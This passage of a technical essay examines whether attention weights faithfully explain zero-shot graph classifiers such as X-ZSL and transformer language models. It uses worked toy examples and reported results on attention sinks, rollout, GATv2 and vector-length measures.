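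A correct list of what went into a prediction can still mislead. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) examines text classifiers in which one component selects some words and another makes the prediction from those words alone. A further network, trained only on the positions of the selected words, could predict one system's classifications of film reviews 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. This doesn't prove that the classifier used the positions, but nothing in the design prevents it. Similarly, a reader told that the zebra class went into the horse classifier will probably imagine that the zebra's shape did, but its vector could have supplied something else, such as a response to dry grass.

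The same issue arises with current language models. Natural language autoencoders turn a model's internal state into an English description, and training rewards a description if a second network can rebuild the state from it. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description could contain enough information to identify the state and still be wrong about what the state does. They prefer tests that intervene in the model. In one, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas and found an internal feature for Texas. When they replaced it with one for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This experiment could have exposed a wrong explanation. Deleting the zebra is the same kind of test, unlike asking people to rate a sentence about the zebra.

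### Explaining a classifier and explaining a prediction

Why the system has this horse classifier is a different question from why it called this picture a horse. The first question has one answer for each class, while the second has a separate answer for each picture.

Attention weights are usually evidence about an individual prediction. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (Rizzo, Veneri et al., 2022) classes them as local, meaning tied to a particular input. This is correct for a text classifier, which computes new weights over the words of each text. The weights in a class graph, however, are the same for every picture of a horse.

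Zebra's contribution to the score varies with the picture, however. In the example with stripes, the picture of a horse scored 1.4, of which Zebra's vector supplied 0.6 and Donkey's 0.8. The okapi scored 3.2, of which Zebra supplied 2.4 and Donkey again 0.8. The attention weights were 0.6 and 0.4 both times, but Donkey contributed more to the horse's score and Zebra more to the okapi's.

A prediction also depends on the scores of the other classes. The system predicts "horse" because horse scored higher than cow, deer and the rest. If the zebra's vector adds 0.6 to both the horse score and the cow score, it helped to build both classifiers but did not affect which of the two scored higher.

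Some purposes require an explanation of the individual case. American lenders must tell a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the refusal, and the official guidance, which Shanklin and colleagues discuss, requires those reasons to describe factors the lender actually considered or scored. Explaining how the lender built its scoring model would not tell the applicant why the lender refused this application.

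Explanations of single predictions can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction from trusting a model. They trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was 94% accurate on test data. Their explanation of one prediction showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism, so the classifier had learned an accident of the dataset. A horse classifier could similarly rely on the fence in the background, but an explanation that names the zebra for every picture would not reveal this.

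### The argument for high-attention classes

Rizzo and colleagues divide an explanation into evidence, such as an attention weight, and an interpretation, which is a testable hypothesis about what the evidence means. That the horse gives the zebra a weight of 0.6 is a fact about the model. That the zebra is therefore the evidence for the horse classifier is an interpretation, and it needs an argument along these lines:

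1. **Transfer.** Seen classes shape the unseen classifier through attention.
2. **Weight.** A seen class's attention weight measures its contribution to that classifier.
3. **Alternatives.** Other attention weights would have given another result.
4. **Removal.** Removing a high-weight class matters more than removing a low-weight one.
5. **Shared facts.** Facts that the seen and unseen classes have in common make the transfer reasonable.
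6. **Conclusion.** Therefore, the seen classes with the highest attention weights explain and justify the unseen classifier.

Geng and colleagues make claims close to Transfer, Weight and Shared facts. Alternatives and Removal come from research on attention in text models, where they are the usual tests. The premises support different readings, and a weaker conclusion doesn't need most of them.

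| Premise | Reading it supports | What is left without it |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Ingredient | A comparison of two animals |
| Weight | Ingredient, with an amount | An unranked list of ingredients |
| Alternatives | Dependence on the weights | One possible account among several |
| Removal | Dependence on the class | An ingredient that may be dispensable |
| Shared facts | Trust | An account of the classifier's origin, good or bad |

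Transfer is the only premise that every version needs. Without it, the attention weights are unrelated to the classifier. Weight is nearly as important in practice, because all the neighbours contribute and there must be some reason for X-ZSL to name only a few.

The Alternatives condition is easier to give up. In the example with identical vectors, weights of 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same horse classifier as 0.6 and 0.4, but would rank Donkey first. One can reply, as *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) does, that attention provides an explanation and not the only one. But then "zebra first" is one of several rankings that fit the same classifier.

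Whether Removal is necessary depends on the purpose. An engineer deciding which seen classes need better photographs requires it, but someone describing how the classifier was formed does not. Removal tests also have a weakness. Jacovi and Goldberg trace these tests to the assumption that inputs contribute independently, which they do not endorse. The assumption fails if Zebra and Donkey have identical vectors, because removing either class changes nothing and removing both leaves no classifier.

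Someone interested only in how the classifier reached its prediction can drop the Shared facts premise. Someone could also keep that premise and drop Weight, Alternatives and Removal. Attention would then be a way to find animals worth comparing with the horse, and the shared facts alone would have to justify trusting the prediction. None of the premises is about persuasion, which human raters would have to assess.

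Even if every premise is true, the conclusion is about the classifier as a whole. To cite the zebra as the reason for calling a particular picture a horse, one would also have to show that the zebra's share of the score helped horse score higher than the other classes on that picture.

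## What a seen class passes on to an unseen classifier

Under the Transfer premise, seen classes shape the unseen classifier through attention. The zebra class can pass on both the word vector for its name and its own classifier, which an image network learned from photographs of zebras, to the horse classifier. In the design that X-ZSL builds on, the word vector passes through the graph, where the attention weights apply, each time the network predicts a classifier. The photographs have their effect earlier, during training.

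### The attention route

After training, the matrices are fixed, and the network's only inputs are the word vectors and the graph, so it receives no images of zebras. Zebra's contribution to the horse classifier in an attention layer is α W h, where α is Zebra's attention weight and h is its current vector. In a one-layer network, h is the word vector for "zebra", which comes from text. If there are earlier layers, h is a mixture of the word vectors of Zebra and the classes around it.

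The network's prediction for Zebra is the output at Zebra's own node, which is a weighted sum over Zebra's neighbours. Training compares this output, not W h, with the real zebra classifier. In the journal version of X-ZSL, a class does not attend to itself, so Zebra's W h is not even part of the zebra prediction. What Horse receives from Zebra is therefore not guaranteed to resemble a zebra classifier.

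Wang and colleagues checked whether their network simply copied the classifiers of nearby classes. For each of the 88 unseen classes in their smaller experiment, they measured the distance from the predicted classifier to the closest classifier among training classes within three edges. For scale, the classifier for "wooden spoon" is 0.26 from the one for "spoon" and 0.78 from the one for Optimus Prime, a fictional robot. They concluded that the predicted classifiers were quite different from their neighbours.

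X-ZSL does not seem to differ in any relevant way. Geng and colleagues combine embeddings of class names with the class hierarchy as the network's background knowledge. In a sentence that puzzled both Gromann and Cochez, Geng and colleagues call the image classifiers "the training supervision", so the classifiers are targets, not inputs. Yet *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph* gives a sample explanation in which Cat and Cheetah transfer "their local features to the visual features of Serval", and cites the ears and the coat. The attention weights of Cat and Cheetah cannot show this, because the vectors they multiply come from the words "cat" and "cheetah".

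### The training route

The zebra's photographs matter because the zebra classifier is one of the targets. Training adjusts the matrix W until the output at Zebra's node is close to that classifier, and the same W then helps produce the horse classifier.

For a simple case, it is possible to work out exactly how much each target matters. Take a single layer without the non-linear function, and hold the attention weights fixed. Let xⱼ be the word vector of class j, and let

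zᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ

be the mixture of word vectors that class i receives from its neighbours. The layer's prediction is ŵᵢ = W zᵢ. If there are enough seen classes to determine W, the W with the smallest squared error is

W = ( Σₛ wₛ zₛᵀ ) G⁻¹, where G = Σₛ zₛ zₛᵀ

Both sums run over the seen classes, and wₛ is the real classifier of seen class s. The prediction for an unseen class u is then

ŵᵤ = W zᵤ = Σₛ cₛ wₛ, where cₛ = zₛᵀ G⁻¹ zᵤ

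The unseen classifier is a weighted sum of the seen classes' real classifiers, roughly as a reader would imagine from an X-ZSL explanation. But the weights are the coefficients c, not the attention weights α. A seen class's coefficient depends on how its mixture relates to those of the unseen class and all the other seen classes. Attention influences the coefficients because it determines the mixtures, but a seen class can have a large coefficient without any edge to the unseen class.

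Suppose Horse has a single neighbour, Zebra, which therefore gets an attention weight of 1. Zebra's word vector is (1, 1), so this is also Horse's mixture. There are three seen classes:

| Seen class | Attention weight from Horse | Own mixture z | Coefficient c in the horse classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 1 | (1, −1) | 0 |
| Donkey | none (no edge) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Moose | none (no edge) | (0, 1) | 1 |

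The horse classifier is the sum of the donkey and moose classifiers. Relearning the zebra classifier from mislabelled pictures of giraffes and retraining W would not change the horse classifier if the attention weights stayed the same. Zebra's name still matters a great deal, because a different word vector for it would give Horse a different mixture of classifiers.

These numbers are deliberately extreme. Real networks also have non-linear functions and several layers, and they learn the attention weights together with W, so the formula no longer holds exactly, but they have the same two routes. A seen class with no attention link to an unseen class can still affect the unseen class's classifier, and a high attention weight is not enough by itself to establish that the classifier uses visual evidence from the seen class's images. Both statements are inferred from the architecture and have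 not been tested here by experiment. Measuring the effect of the zebra's photographs directly would require retraining without them.

The first inference has some experimental support. Wang and colleagues compared their network with an earlier method that maps word vectors directly to image features without a graph, so seen classes can influence unseen ones only through shared parameters. On the two-edge ImageNet task, where guessing would be right less than 0.1% of the time, the earlier method scored 7.8% with GloVe word vectors and 13.0% with word vectors trained on Google News. Wang and colleagues' network, using the same image network, scored 18.5% with GloVe and 18.3% with the Google News vectors. The graph clearly helps, but shared parameters alone can raise accuracy well above chance.

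The timing of the two routes is easiest to see when a class is added to the graph after training. *Zero-Shot Learning with Common Sense Knowledge Graphs* (Nayak and Bach, 2020) presents ZSL-KG, a system that can run on a different graph from the one used in training. It can produce a classifier for a newly added class without retraining. The photographs of the seen classes had their whole effect during training, before the new class was added.

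Attention brings the word vector for "zebra" into the horse classifier, which satisfies the ingredient reading in a thin sense. But most people would take "through attention" to explain how the zebra's appearance transfers, and for that it is at best a partial explanation. Attention determines how the word vectors mix, and the shared matrices turn the mixture into something visual.

### Nodes without images

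Most nodes in these graphs have no images. In the graph for Wang and colleagues' smaller experiment, only 704 of the 14,612 nodes had any, and 88 of those were the unseen classes. The rest have a word vector and some edges, but no classifier to use as a training target. They can still receive attention because the softmax runs over all the neighbours, and any weight they get leaves less for the seen classes.

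In the WordNet hierarchy, Zebra and Horse are connected only through "equine". If an attention layer follows only the hierarchy's edges, a seen class can receive direct attention from an unseen class only when it is that class's parent or child, as spoonbill is the parent of roseate spoonbill.

Zebra can still affect Horse through two layers. The first layer combines Zebra's word vector into Equine's representation, and the second combines Equine's representation into Horse's. Suppose Zebra's weight is 0.3 in the first layer and Equine's is 0.5 in the second. If we ignore the non-linear function, Zebra's word vector contributes to Horse with a weight of 0.15. But the last layer's weights for Horse include one for Equine and none for Zebra, so an explanation that keeps only the seen classes on that list would discard Equine and, with it, Zebra's contribution. X-ZSL has ordinary graph convolutions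 before its attention layer, so its explanations could miss classes in the same way.

Kampffmeyer and colleagues found this two-step pattern in their own network. In its first phase each class collects vectors from its descendants, and in the second from its ancestors, with one learned weight for each distance:

| Distance in the hierarchy | Weight in the first phase (descendants) | Weight in the second phase (ancestors) |
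|---|---|---|
| The class itself | 0.244 | 0.493 |
| One edge | 0.476 | 0.322 |
| Two edges | 0.162 | 0.097 |
| Three edges | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| Four or more edges | 0.058 | 0.041 |

Broader categories gather information mainly from their immediate descendants, then pass the result down. Even with this network's many additional edges, Zebra can reach Horse only through a shared ancestor, because neither class is an ancestor of the other. Almost half of the weight in the second phase goes to the class itself. The journal version of X-ZSL leaves this out.

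A network with one hidden layer has two rounds of mixing, so information can travel two edges, which is enough to link sister species such as the horse and the zebra. Short paths alone don't make predictions accurate, though. Wang and colleagues tried a star-shaped graph in which every class was connected only to one central node. Every class was then within two edges of every other, but accuracy on the 88 unseen classes was 1.1%, the same as guessing. Because all the classes have the same single neighbour, the network has little information to tell them apart.

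A class may also have no attention weights of its own. ZSL-KG uses ConceptNet, a large graph of everyday facts, and picks each node's neighbours by simulating random walks and keeping the nodes they reach most often. The neighbours then attend to one another, and the system can average the results. Such a model has no single attention weight from Horse to Zebra.

### Does learned attention make predictions better?

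If attention weights identify the most useful neighbours, a network that learns them should predict better than one that takes an average. In the 2018 results of Kampffmeyer and colleagues, graph attention did slightly worse on the two-edge task, with 24.1% accuracy against 24.8% for plain averaging. The difference is probably not just noise, because three runs of the averaging network, after some retraining of the image network, had a standard deviation of only 0.03 points, although there is no such figure for the attention networks. The difference almost disappears if the correct class only has to be among the top 20 (79.6% for averaging and 79.4% for attention with one hidden layer).

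Kampffmeyer and colleagues suspected that attention caused overfitting, because it makes the model more complex and few nodes in the graph have a known classifier. This is plausible, since the network learns its weights from 1,000 seen classes and then uses them on a graph of some 30,000 nodes, but it remained a hypothesis. Extra parameters are unlikely to be the reason, since their averaging network already has 4,810,752 and one set of attention weights per layer would add only about 8,200 by the formula of Veličković and colleagues. If complexity is to blame, it must be because attention can treat every pair of classes differently. One test would be whether the attention network fits the seen classifiers better but does worse on the unseen classes.

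Learned weights did help in one case. When Kampffmeyer and colleagues connected each class to all its ancestors and descendants, learning a weight for each distance raised accuracy from 23.8% to 24.6% before any retraining of the image network, and from 25.4% to 26.6% after it. The first gain only brought accuracy back to about that of the simpler network without the additional edges. The weights seem to have helped mainly by reducing the influence of distant classes, which the simpler network did not include.

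Later researchers have reported gains from attention. In *Attention-Based Graph Convolutional Network for Zero-Shot Learning with Pre-Training*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) added it to both a graph convolutional network and the densely connected design of Kampffmeyer and colleagues. They report that their models were effective in experiments under different pre-training settings, though the abstract does not give the size of the gain. They also changed the loss function, which they say improved the classifier further, so comparing the finished system with older ones would not isolate the effect of attention.

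The abstract by Geng, Chen and colleagues likewise claims better recognition accuracy for X-ZSL without a figure. Their baselines included the networks of Wang and colleagues and of Kampffmeyer and colleagues. When Gromann reviewed the first submission by Geng and colleagues, she asked whether the attention layer was the only thing that distinguished their classifier from the one by Wang and colleagues. If it was, the comparison between the two would be a reasonable test of attention, provided that both networks had the same training. That condition matters, as the results of Kampffmeyer and colleagues on the two-edge task make clear:

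| Network | Training epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, as first published | 300 | 19.8% |
| The same design, rebuilt by Kampffmeyer and colleagues | 300 | 21.4% |
| The same, trained for longer | 3,000 | 23.5% |
| One hidden layer, plain average | 3,000 | 24.8% |
| One hidden layer, graph attention | 3,000 | 24.1% |

Training the same network for longer added 2.1 points, three times the gap between attention and averaging. So a new attention network could beat the published 19.8% by several points even if attention contributed nothing. A fair comparison would require rebuilding the averaging network and training it alongside the new one. Gromann had good reason to ask what baseline some of the figures in the X-ZSL article referred to.

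The results for ZSL-KG are harder still to interpret. Nayak and Bach tested it on sorting the people, places and things named in a text into fine-grained types. By the strictest measure, it scored 45.2% on the OntoNotes dataset, where the best of three WordNet-based networks scored 42.6%. On BBN, another dataset, it scored 26.7% against 24.9%, but that 1.8-point difference is smaller than ZSL-KG's standard error of 2.4 points. ZSL-KG also used ConceptNet instead of WordNet, and the richer graph may explain some or all of the improvement.

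### Why equal accuracy does not make the weights irrelevant

Attention weights may still matter in a network that uses them, even if averaging works as well. The averaging network and the attention network are trained separately, and training adjusts each one's matrices to suit its own way of mixing.

In the Serval example, attention weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 gave the classifier (0.53, 0.49). A network that takes plain averages could arrive at the same classifier by learning other transformed vectors:

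| Seen neighbour | Vector in the attention network | Vector in the averaging network |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.40, 0.20) |
| Cheetah | (2, 1) | (1.47, 0.73) |
| Lion | (−1, 2) | (−0.27, 0.54) |

The two networks would then score every picture identically. But if someone replaced each attention weight in the trained attention network with one third, its Serval classifier would become (0.40, 1.03), and a picture with features (0, 1) would score twice as high as before. The attention network therefore depends on its weights, even though the other network gives the same scores without them. To find out whether a trained model ignores its attention weights, researchers have to change them inside that model, as they have done with text classifiers.

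Two networks with the same accuracy may also get different images right, so the 24.1% and 24.8% classified correctly in the ImageNet comparison might not be mostly the same images.

Equal accuracy shows that the task can be learned without learned attention. This undermines one argument for X-ZSL's explanations, namely that the weights must be meaningful because the classifier works.

### Transformers with frozen or random attention

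Transformers, the networks behind current language models, allow a more thorough test of how much learned attention matters. For each token (a word or part of one), a transformer computes attention weights over the tokens so far by comparing vectors called queries and keys, which are produced by two learned matrices. Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, trained ordinary transformers alongside two simplified kinds. In the first, Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while the rest of the network learns. The second, MixiT, has no queries or keys and mixes the tokens with fixed random numbers that are the same for every text.

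| Task | Ordinary transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling positive from negative Yelp reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Adding two ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking whether brackets balance | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Following a chain of earlier tokens | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Looking up a value in a list of up to 30 pairs | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |

The model could still do the first three tasks even with fixed random mixing, but not the last two. To look up a value, it must find a particular item whose position differs from text to text, which it cannot do with fixed weights.

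Frozen-QK did much better at it because its attention weights still depend on the text and change during training, as training changes the vectors that enter the frozen matrices. Dong and colleagues found that the model had formed an induction head, an attention pattern that locates an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves what came after it. Graph attention could adapt similarly. With its scoring vector a frozen at random values, training could still change the attention weights through W, which also enters the scores.

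Dong and colleagues call Frozen-QK competitive at predicting the next token, which slightly overstates its results on Wikipedia text, one of their two datasets. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among (so lower is better), was about 16 there for the ordinary transformer, 22 for Frozen-QK and 42 for MixiT. On the other dataset, educational web pages, Frozen-QK was only about 12% worse than the ordinary transformer.

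The Yelp result is the hardest to reconcile with treating attention as evidence, because it shows that a model can be accurate even when its weights don't identify relevant words. MixiT was the most accurate of the three, yet its mixing weights do not depend on a review's content. Citing the most heavily weighted words as reasons for its prediction would mean citing words at random positions in the text.

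Class graphs are probably more like the Yelp task than the lookup task, because their classes and edges normally stay the same between training and use. The network therefore never has to find an item in a new place, and training can fit W to whatever mixing the graph provides. That would explain why plain averaging does so well. However, this is an analogy, and it doesn't show that random weights would work equally well on every graph.

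Another result from Dong and colleagues is a reason to be cautious about ties. All three models scored 100% on a test of memorising arbitrary pairs. In a harder comparison using smaller models, not all of which could store every pair, the ordinary transformer still scored 100%, but Frozen-QK fell to 69% and MixiT to 67%. Learned attention had helped with memorising all along, but the easier test could not show it.

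## Whether an attention weight measures a contribution

In the Serval example, Cat has the largest attention weight. If the Weight premise is right, Cat also contributed most to the Serval classifier. Any picture allows a check, because its Serval score is a sum with one term for each neighbour. The term is the neighbour's attention weight times the dot product of its transformed vector with the image's features. For an image with features (1, 1), the sum works out as follows:

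| Seen neighbour | Attention weight | Dot product with the image | Contribution | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.665 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 19% |
| Cheetah | 0.245 | 3 | 0.73 | 72% |
| Lion | 0.090 | 1 | 0.09 | 9% |
| Total | 1 | | 1.02 | 100% |

For this picture, Cat has two thirds of the weight but supplies less than a fifth of the score. Cat's transformed vector points in the same direction as Cheetah's but is a tenth as long, so Cheetah contributes about 3.7 times as much as Cat on every picture. An explanation that names Cat first therefore always ranks these two in the wrong order.

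The general formula for the score of class i is

s(i) = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ (W hⱼ · x)

and the contribution of neighbour j is its term in this sum, αᵢⱼ (W hⱼ · x). It depends on the attention weight, on the length of the vector W hⱼ, and on how well the vector's direction matches the image. The weights are sure to rank the contributions correctly only if the dot products are all equal and positive. Otherwise, it depends on whether the differences between the weights are large enough to outweigh the rest.

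Contributions can also be negative. A picture with features (1, 0) has a Serval score of 0.53, to which Lion contributes −0.09. Softmax weights are always positive, so they cannot show that a class lowered the score.

The toy example leaves out two steps of a real network. Rescaling the classifier to length one doesn't change the relative sizes of the contributions, because it multiplies them all by the same number. Applying a non-linear function after the sum causes more trouble, because the result no longer splits neatly into one part for each neighbour.

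### Vector length in BERT

A transformer's attention layer also adds up transformed vectors, each multiplied by a weight, so the same problem can arise. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured how much it matters in BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words. They proposed judging an input's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, ‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) is the transformed vector, instead of by the weight α alone.

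Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large weights to the separator, a token that marks the end of a passage, yet changing those weights did not affect its guesses at missing words. Kobayashi and colleagues ran 992 pairs of Wikipedia paragraphs through the model and found that the separators with the largest weights tended to have the shortest vectors. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69, on a scale where −1 means exactly opposite orders. The short vectors largely offset the large weights, so the separators contributed little.

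For tokens other than special markers, commas and full stops, the correlation was only −0.06, so there was no such systematic cancelling. BERT does discount common words, but it does so through the vectors, so the weights alone don't show it. The rarer a word, the longer its transformed vector (a rank correlation of 0.75), while its attention weight was almost unrelated to its frequency (0.06).

The problem is usually smaller than the toy example suggests. Within a typical attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer), the standard deviation of the vectors' lengths was 22% of their mean. If one word has three times the weight of another, variation of that size will rarely make the lower-weighted word contribute more. In the most variable head, however, the longest vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. For X-ZSL, whether the weights measure contributions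 depends on the lengths of the vectors W hⱼ. The network already computes these vectors, so its explanations could easily include their lengths.

The length of a weighted vector still doesn't measure its contribution to a score, because length ignores direction. In the Serval example, the weighted vectors have lengths of 0.55 for Cheetah, 0.20 for Lion and 0.15 for Cat. Ranking by length correctly puts Cheetah first, but it puts Lion above Cat, which adds twice as much as Lion to the score of the picture with features (1, 1). Length is a reasonable measure in the middle of a network, where there is no single score to explain. At the last layer of a classifier, the dot product is available and is a better measure.

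Kobayashi and colleagues also tested their measure on a system that translates German into English, using it to guess which German word corresponds to each English one. In the best layer, attention weights gave an error rate of 29.8% and weighted lengths gave 25.0%. A standard program for this task had 28.4%. Because people had drawn up the correct answers, the test shows that weighted lengths agree better with human judgement, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The error rate also depends on which English word is matched. When the researchers matched German words to the English word the system was about to produce, instead of the one it had just read, the layer with the greatest weighted lengths had an error rate of 83.0%, much worse than the average layer.

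### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early case of what researchers now call an attention sink, a token that draws a large share of the attention although it has little meaning. In current language models the sink is usually the first token, which is often just a marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that this marker received almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model. They also counted the heads that gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average:

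| Model | Attention heads | Share of heads with a strong sink |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,128 | 78% |

If someone ranked the inputs of such a model by attention weight, the first token would appear to be the main evidence for nearly every answer, just because it comes first.

One head in another model, Gemma 7B, shows how a sink works. The head gives nearly all its attention to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. In the example that Barbero and colleagues plot, the first token has the shortest transformed vector and the apostrophe has the longest. A transformer adds the output of attention to a token's existing vector, so a large weight on a very short vector leaves the token almost unchanged and in effect switches the head off.

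Attention sinks are useful partly because softmax makes a head's weights add up to one. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) explains that the head must therefore put its attention on some token even when none is relevant. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks also keep deep models from mixing their tokens too much. When they changed a single word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much further through Gemma 7B if they had removed the marker at the start of the prompt.

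Papers differ on what causes sinks. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer in which the first token's vector suddenly becomes very large and nearly identical for all texts, and rejects the view that they are an artefact of softmax. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) could create a sink at any position by changing which tokens the token there may attend to or by amplifying the variance of its vector. On both accounts, a token can get a huge weight for reasons unrelated to its meaning. Sinks are also hard to remove. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) describes giving a model a separate, learnable sink to absorb the unneeded attention, but the first token remained a sink in several heads, and the developers dropped the idea.

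A token that adds little content may still be necessary. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model with the marker always in first place, and removing the marker afterwards raised the model's loss sharply, from 2.69 to 7.56. Sinks may also carry some content. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that sinks in models for images and text carry global information that affects the output. So a token can receive a large attention weight, contribute little directly, and still be very important to the model as a whole.

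### One ranking for all classes

The weight that Serval gives to Cat also depends less on Serval than one might expect. Brody, Alon and Yahav (2021), in *How Attentive are Graph Attention Networks?*, proved this for the original graph attention formula, in which the score is eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU(aᵀ[W hᵢ ‖ W hⱼ]). The learned vector a is as long as the two class vectors joined together, so we can cut it into two halves, a₁ and a₂, and write

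eᵢⱼ = LeakyReLU( a₁ᵀW hᵢ + a₂ᵀW hⱼ ) = LeakyReLU( rᵢ + sⱼ )

The number rᵢ depends only on the attending class, and sⱼ only on the neighbour. For Serval, r is the same across all neighbours, so the neighbour with the largest s has the largest sum. LeakyReLU and softmax both preserve order, so that neighbour also gets the largest weight. If Cat outranks Lion for Serval, it also outranks Lion for every other class that has both as neighbours. Brody and colleagues call this static attention.

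The attending class can only affect how evenly the weight is spread. Serval's sums are 2, 1 and 0. Suppose Ocelot and Tiger are also unseen and have the same three neighbours as Serval. Suppose also that r is five points higher for Ocelot than for Serval, and three points lower for Tiger than for Serval.

| Unseen class | Sums for Cat, Cheetah, Lion | After LeakyReLU | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
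| Serval | 2, 1, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Ocelot | 7, 6, 5 | 7, 6, 5 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 |
| Tiger | −1, −2, −3 | −0.2, −0.4, −0.6 | 0.402, 0.329, 0.269 |

Ocelot has the same weights as Serval because its three scores are all higher than Serval's by the same amount. Tiger's weights are more even because LeakyReLU shrinks its negative sums. No value of r could put Lion ahead of Cat, even though a tiger is much more like a lion than like a house cat.

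This can make an explanation misleading. Cat may be the main evidence for Serval only because it has a large s, in which case it will be the main evidence for many other classes too, but a reader will assume that the network found something in common between the two. A class with a large s is a little like an attention sink, although its vector need not be short. One could detect it by averaging the weight that each seen class receives from all its neighbours.

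The restriction applies to each head separately, and only to neighbours that two classes share. With several heads, the average of their weights can rank those neighbours differently for different classes. The number of shared neighbours depends on the graph. In a plain hierarchy, two sister species may share only their parent category, which leaves nothing to rank. In the denser graph of Kampffmeyer and colleagues, they share all their ancestors.

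The first version of X-ZSL, presented in *Human-centric Transfer Learning Explanation via Knowledge Graph*, has this restriction because it uses the original graph attention network. The journal version uses a different attention layer, which has the same restriction if its score also splits into one number for each of the two classes. Kampffmeyer and colleagues also used the original formula when they found that attention slightly lowered accuracy, so their result doesn't show whether a more flexible kind of attention would have helped.

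### A formula that can match pairs

Brody and colleagues designed a simple task to expose the problem. A graph contains k key nodes, each with a letter and a number, and k query nodes, each with only a letter. Every query has an edge to every key. The network must give each query the number paired with its letter, and the pairings change from graph to graph. A single attention layer can solve the task only if each query attends to a different key.

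The original network with one head could not even learn the training examples. In a graph with ten keys, all ten queries attended mostly to the eighth. With eight heads it learned the training examples but did poorly on new ones. A corrected version, GATv2, got everything right with a single head, even with 100 keys. It has the same parts in a different order:

eᵢⱼ = aᵀ LeakyReLU( W [hᵢ ‖ hⱼ] )

The non-linear function now comes before the dot product with a, so the score no longer splits into r and s. The score can now be highest when the query and the key match. For example, suppose each node has a single number, q for the query and k for the key, and W produces the two values q − k and k − q. LeakyReLU shrinks the negative value to a fifth, so the two add up to 0.8 |q − k|. If a is (−1, −1), the score is −0.8 |q − k|, which is highest when q = k.

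GATv2 was more accurate than the original GAT on all the real benchmarks that Brody and colleagues tried, though networks without attention did best on a few. They advise that the original is sufficient if the problem has one global ranking of influential nodes. The original might be accurate enough for some class graphs, but a single global ranking of evidence is implausible, because a seal is better evidence than a horse about a walrus but worse evidence about a donkey.

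### Several layers

Attention weights have a further limitation in networks with more than one layer, where a class can also contribute indirectly. In the earlier example, Zebra's word vector reached Horse through Equine, and multiplying the weights of the two steps gave 0.15.

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) turns this sort of calculation into a method called attention rollout. Rollout multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the final vector and adds up all the paths, which is the same as multiplying the layers' weight matrices together. Because a transformer also carries each token's old vector forward, rollout first halves the attention weights and gives the other half to the token itself.

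They tested it on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural, as in "the key to the cabinets". They replaced each word in turn with a placeholder and measured how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation between those changes and the two kinds of weights, calculated up to each layer:

| Layer | Attention weights | Rollout |
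|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Rollout is far better than the plain weights in the last layer, where people usually look for an explanation. The plain weights do well only in the first layer, before any mixing has happened.

The result may not hold for other models. On DistilBERT, a larger film-review classifier that Abnar and Zuidema took from elsewhere, the last-layer correlation with another measure of importance was 0.09 for the plain weights and 0.13 for rollout. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) fairly criticises them for comparing rollout only with plain attention and not with other methods of assigning relevance. It proposes a method whose result depends on the class being explained, whereas rollout gives the same weights for every class.

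### Paths in a graph attention network

Shin, Li and colleagues (2024) developed a similar method for graph attention, called GAtt, in *Faithful and Accurate Self-Attention Attribution for Message Passing Neural Networks*. GAtt represents the calculation for one target node as a tree, with the target at the root, its neighbours one level down, their neighbours below them, and so on. Each node also counts as its own neighbour. The same edge can appear in several places in the tree. GAtt multiplies the edge's weight at each place by all the later weights on the path to the root, then adds the results.

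In their example, the edge from node 40 to node 27 appears twice in the tree for node 27. In the second layer, it leads directly to the root with a weight of 0.25. In the first layer, it has a weight of 0.9, but node 27's own vector from that layer has a weight of only 0.25 in the second. So the edge's score is 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.475. Earlier researchers usually averaged the edge's weights over the layers, which here gives 0.575.

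The average can include weights that don't affect the target. If Horse is the target of a two-layer network, GAtt leaves out the weight that Equine gives to Zebra in the second layer, because that weight changes only Equine's output, which Horse never receives.

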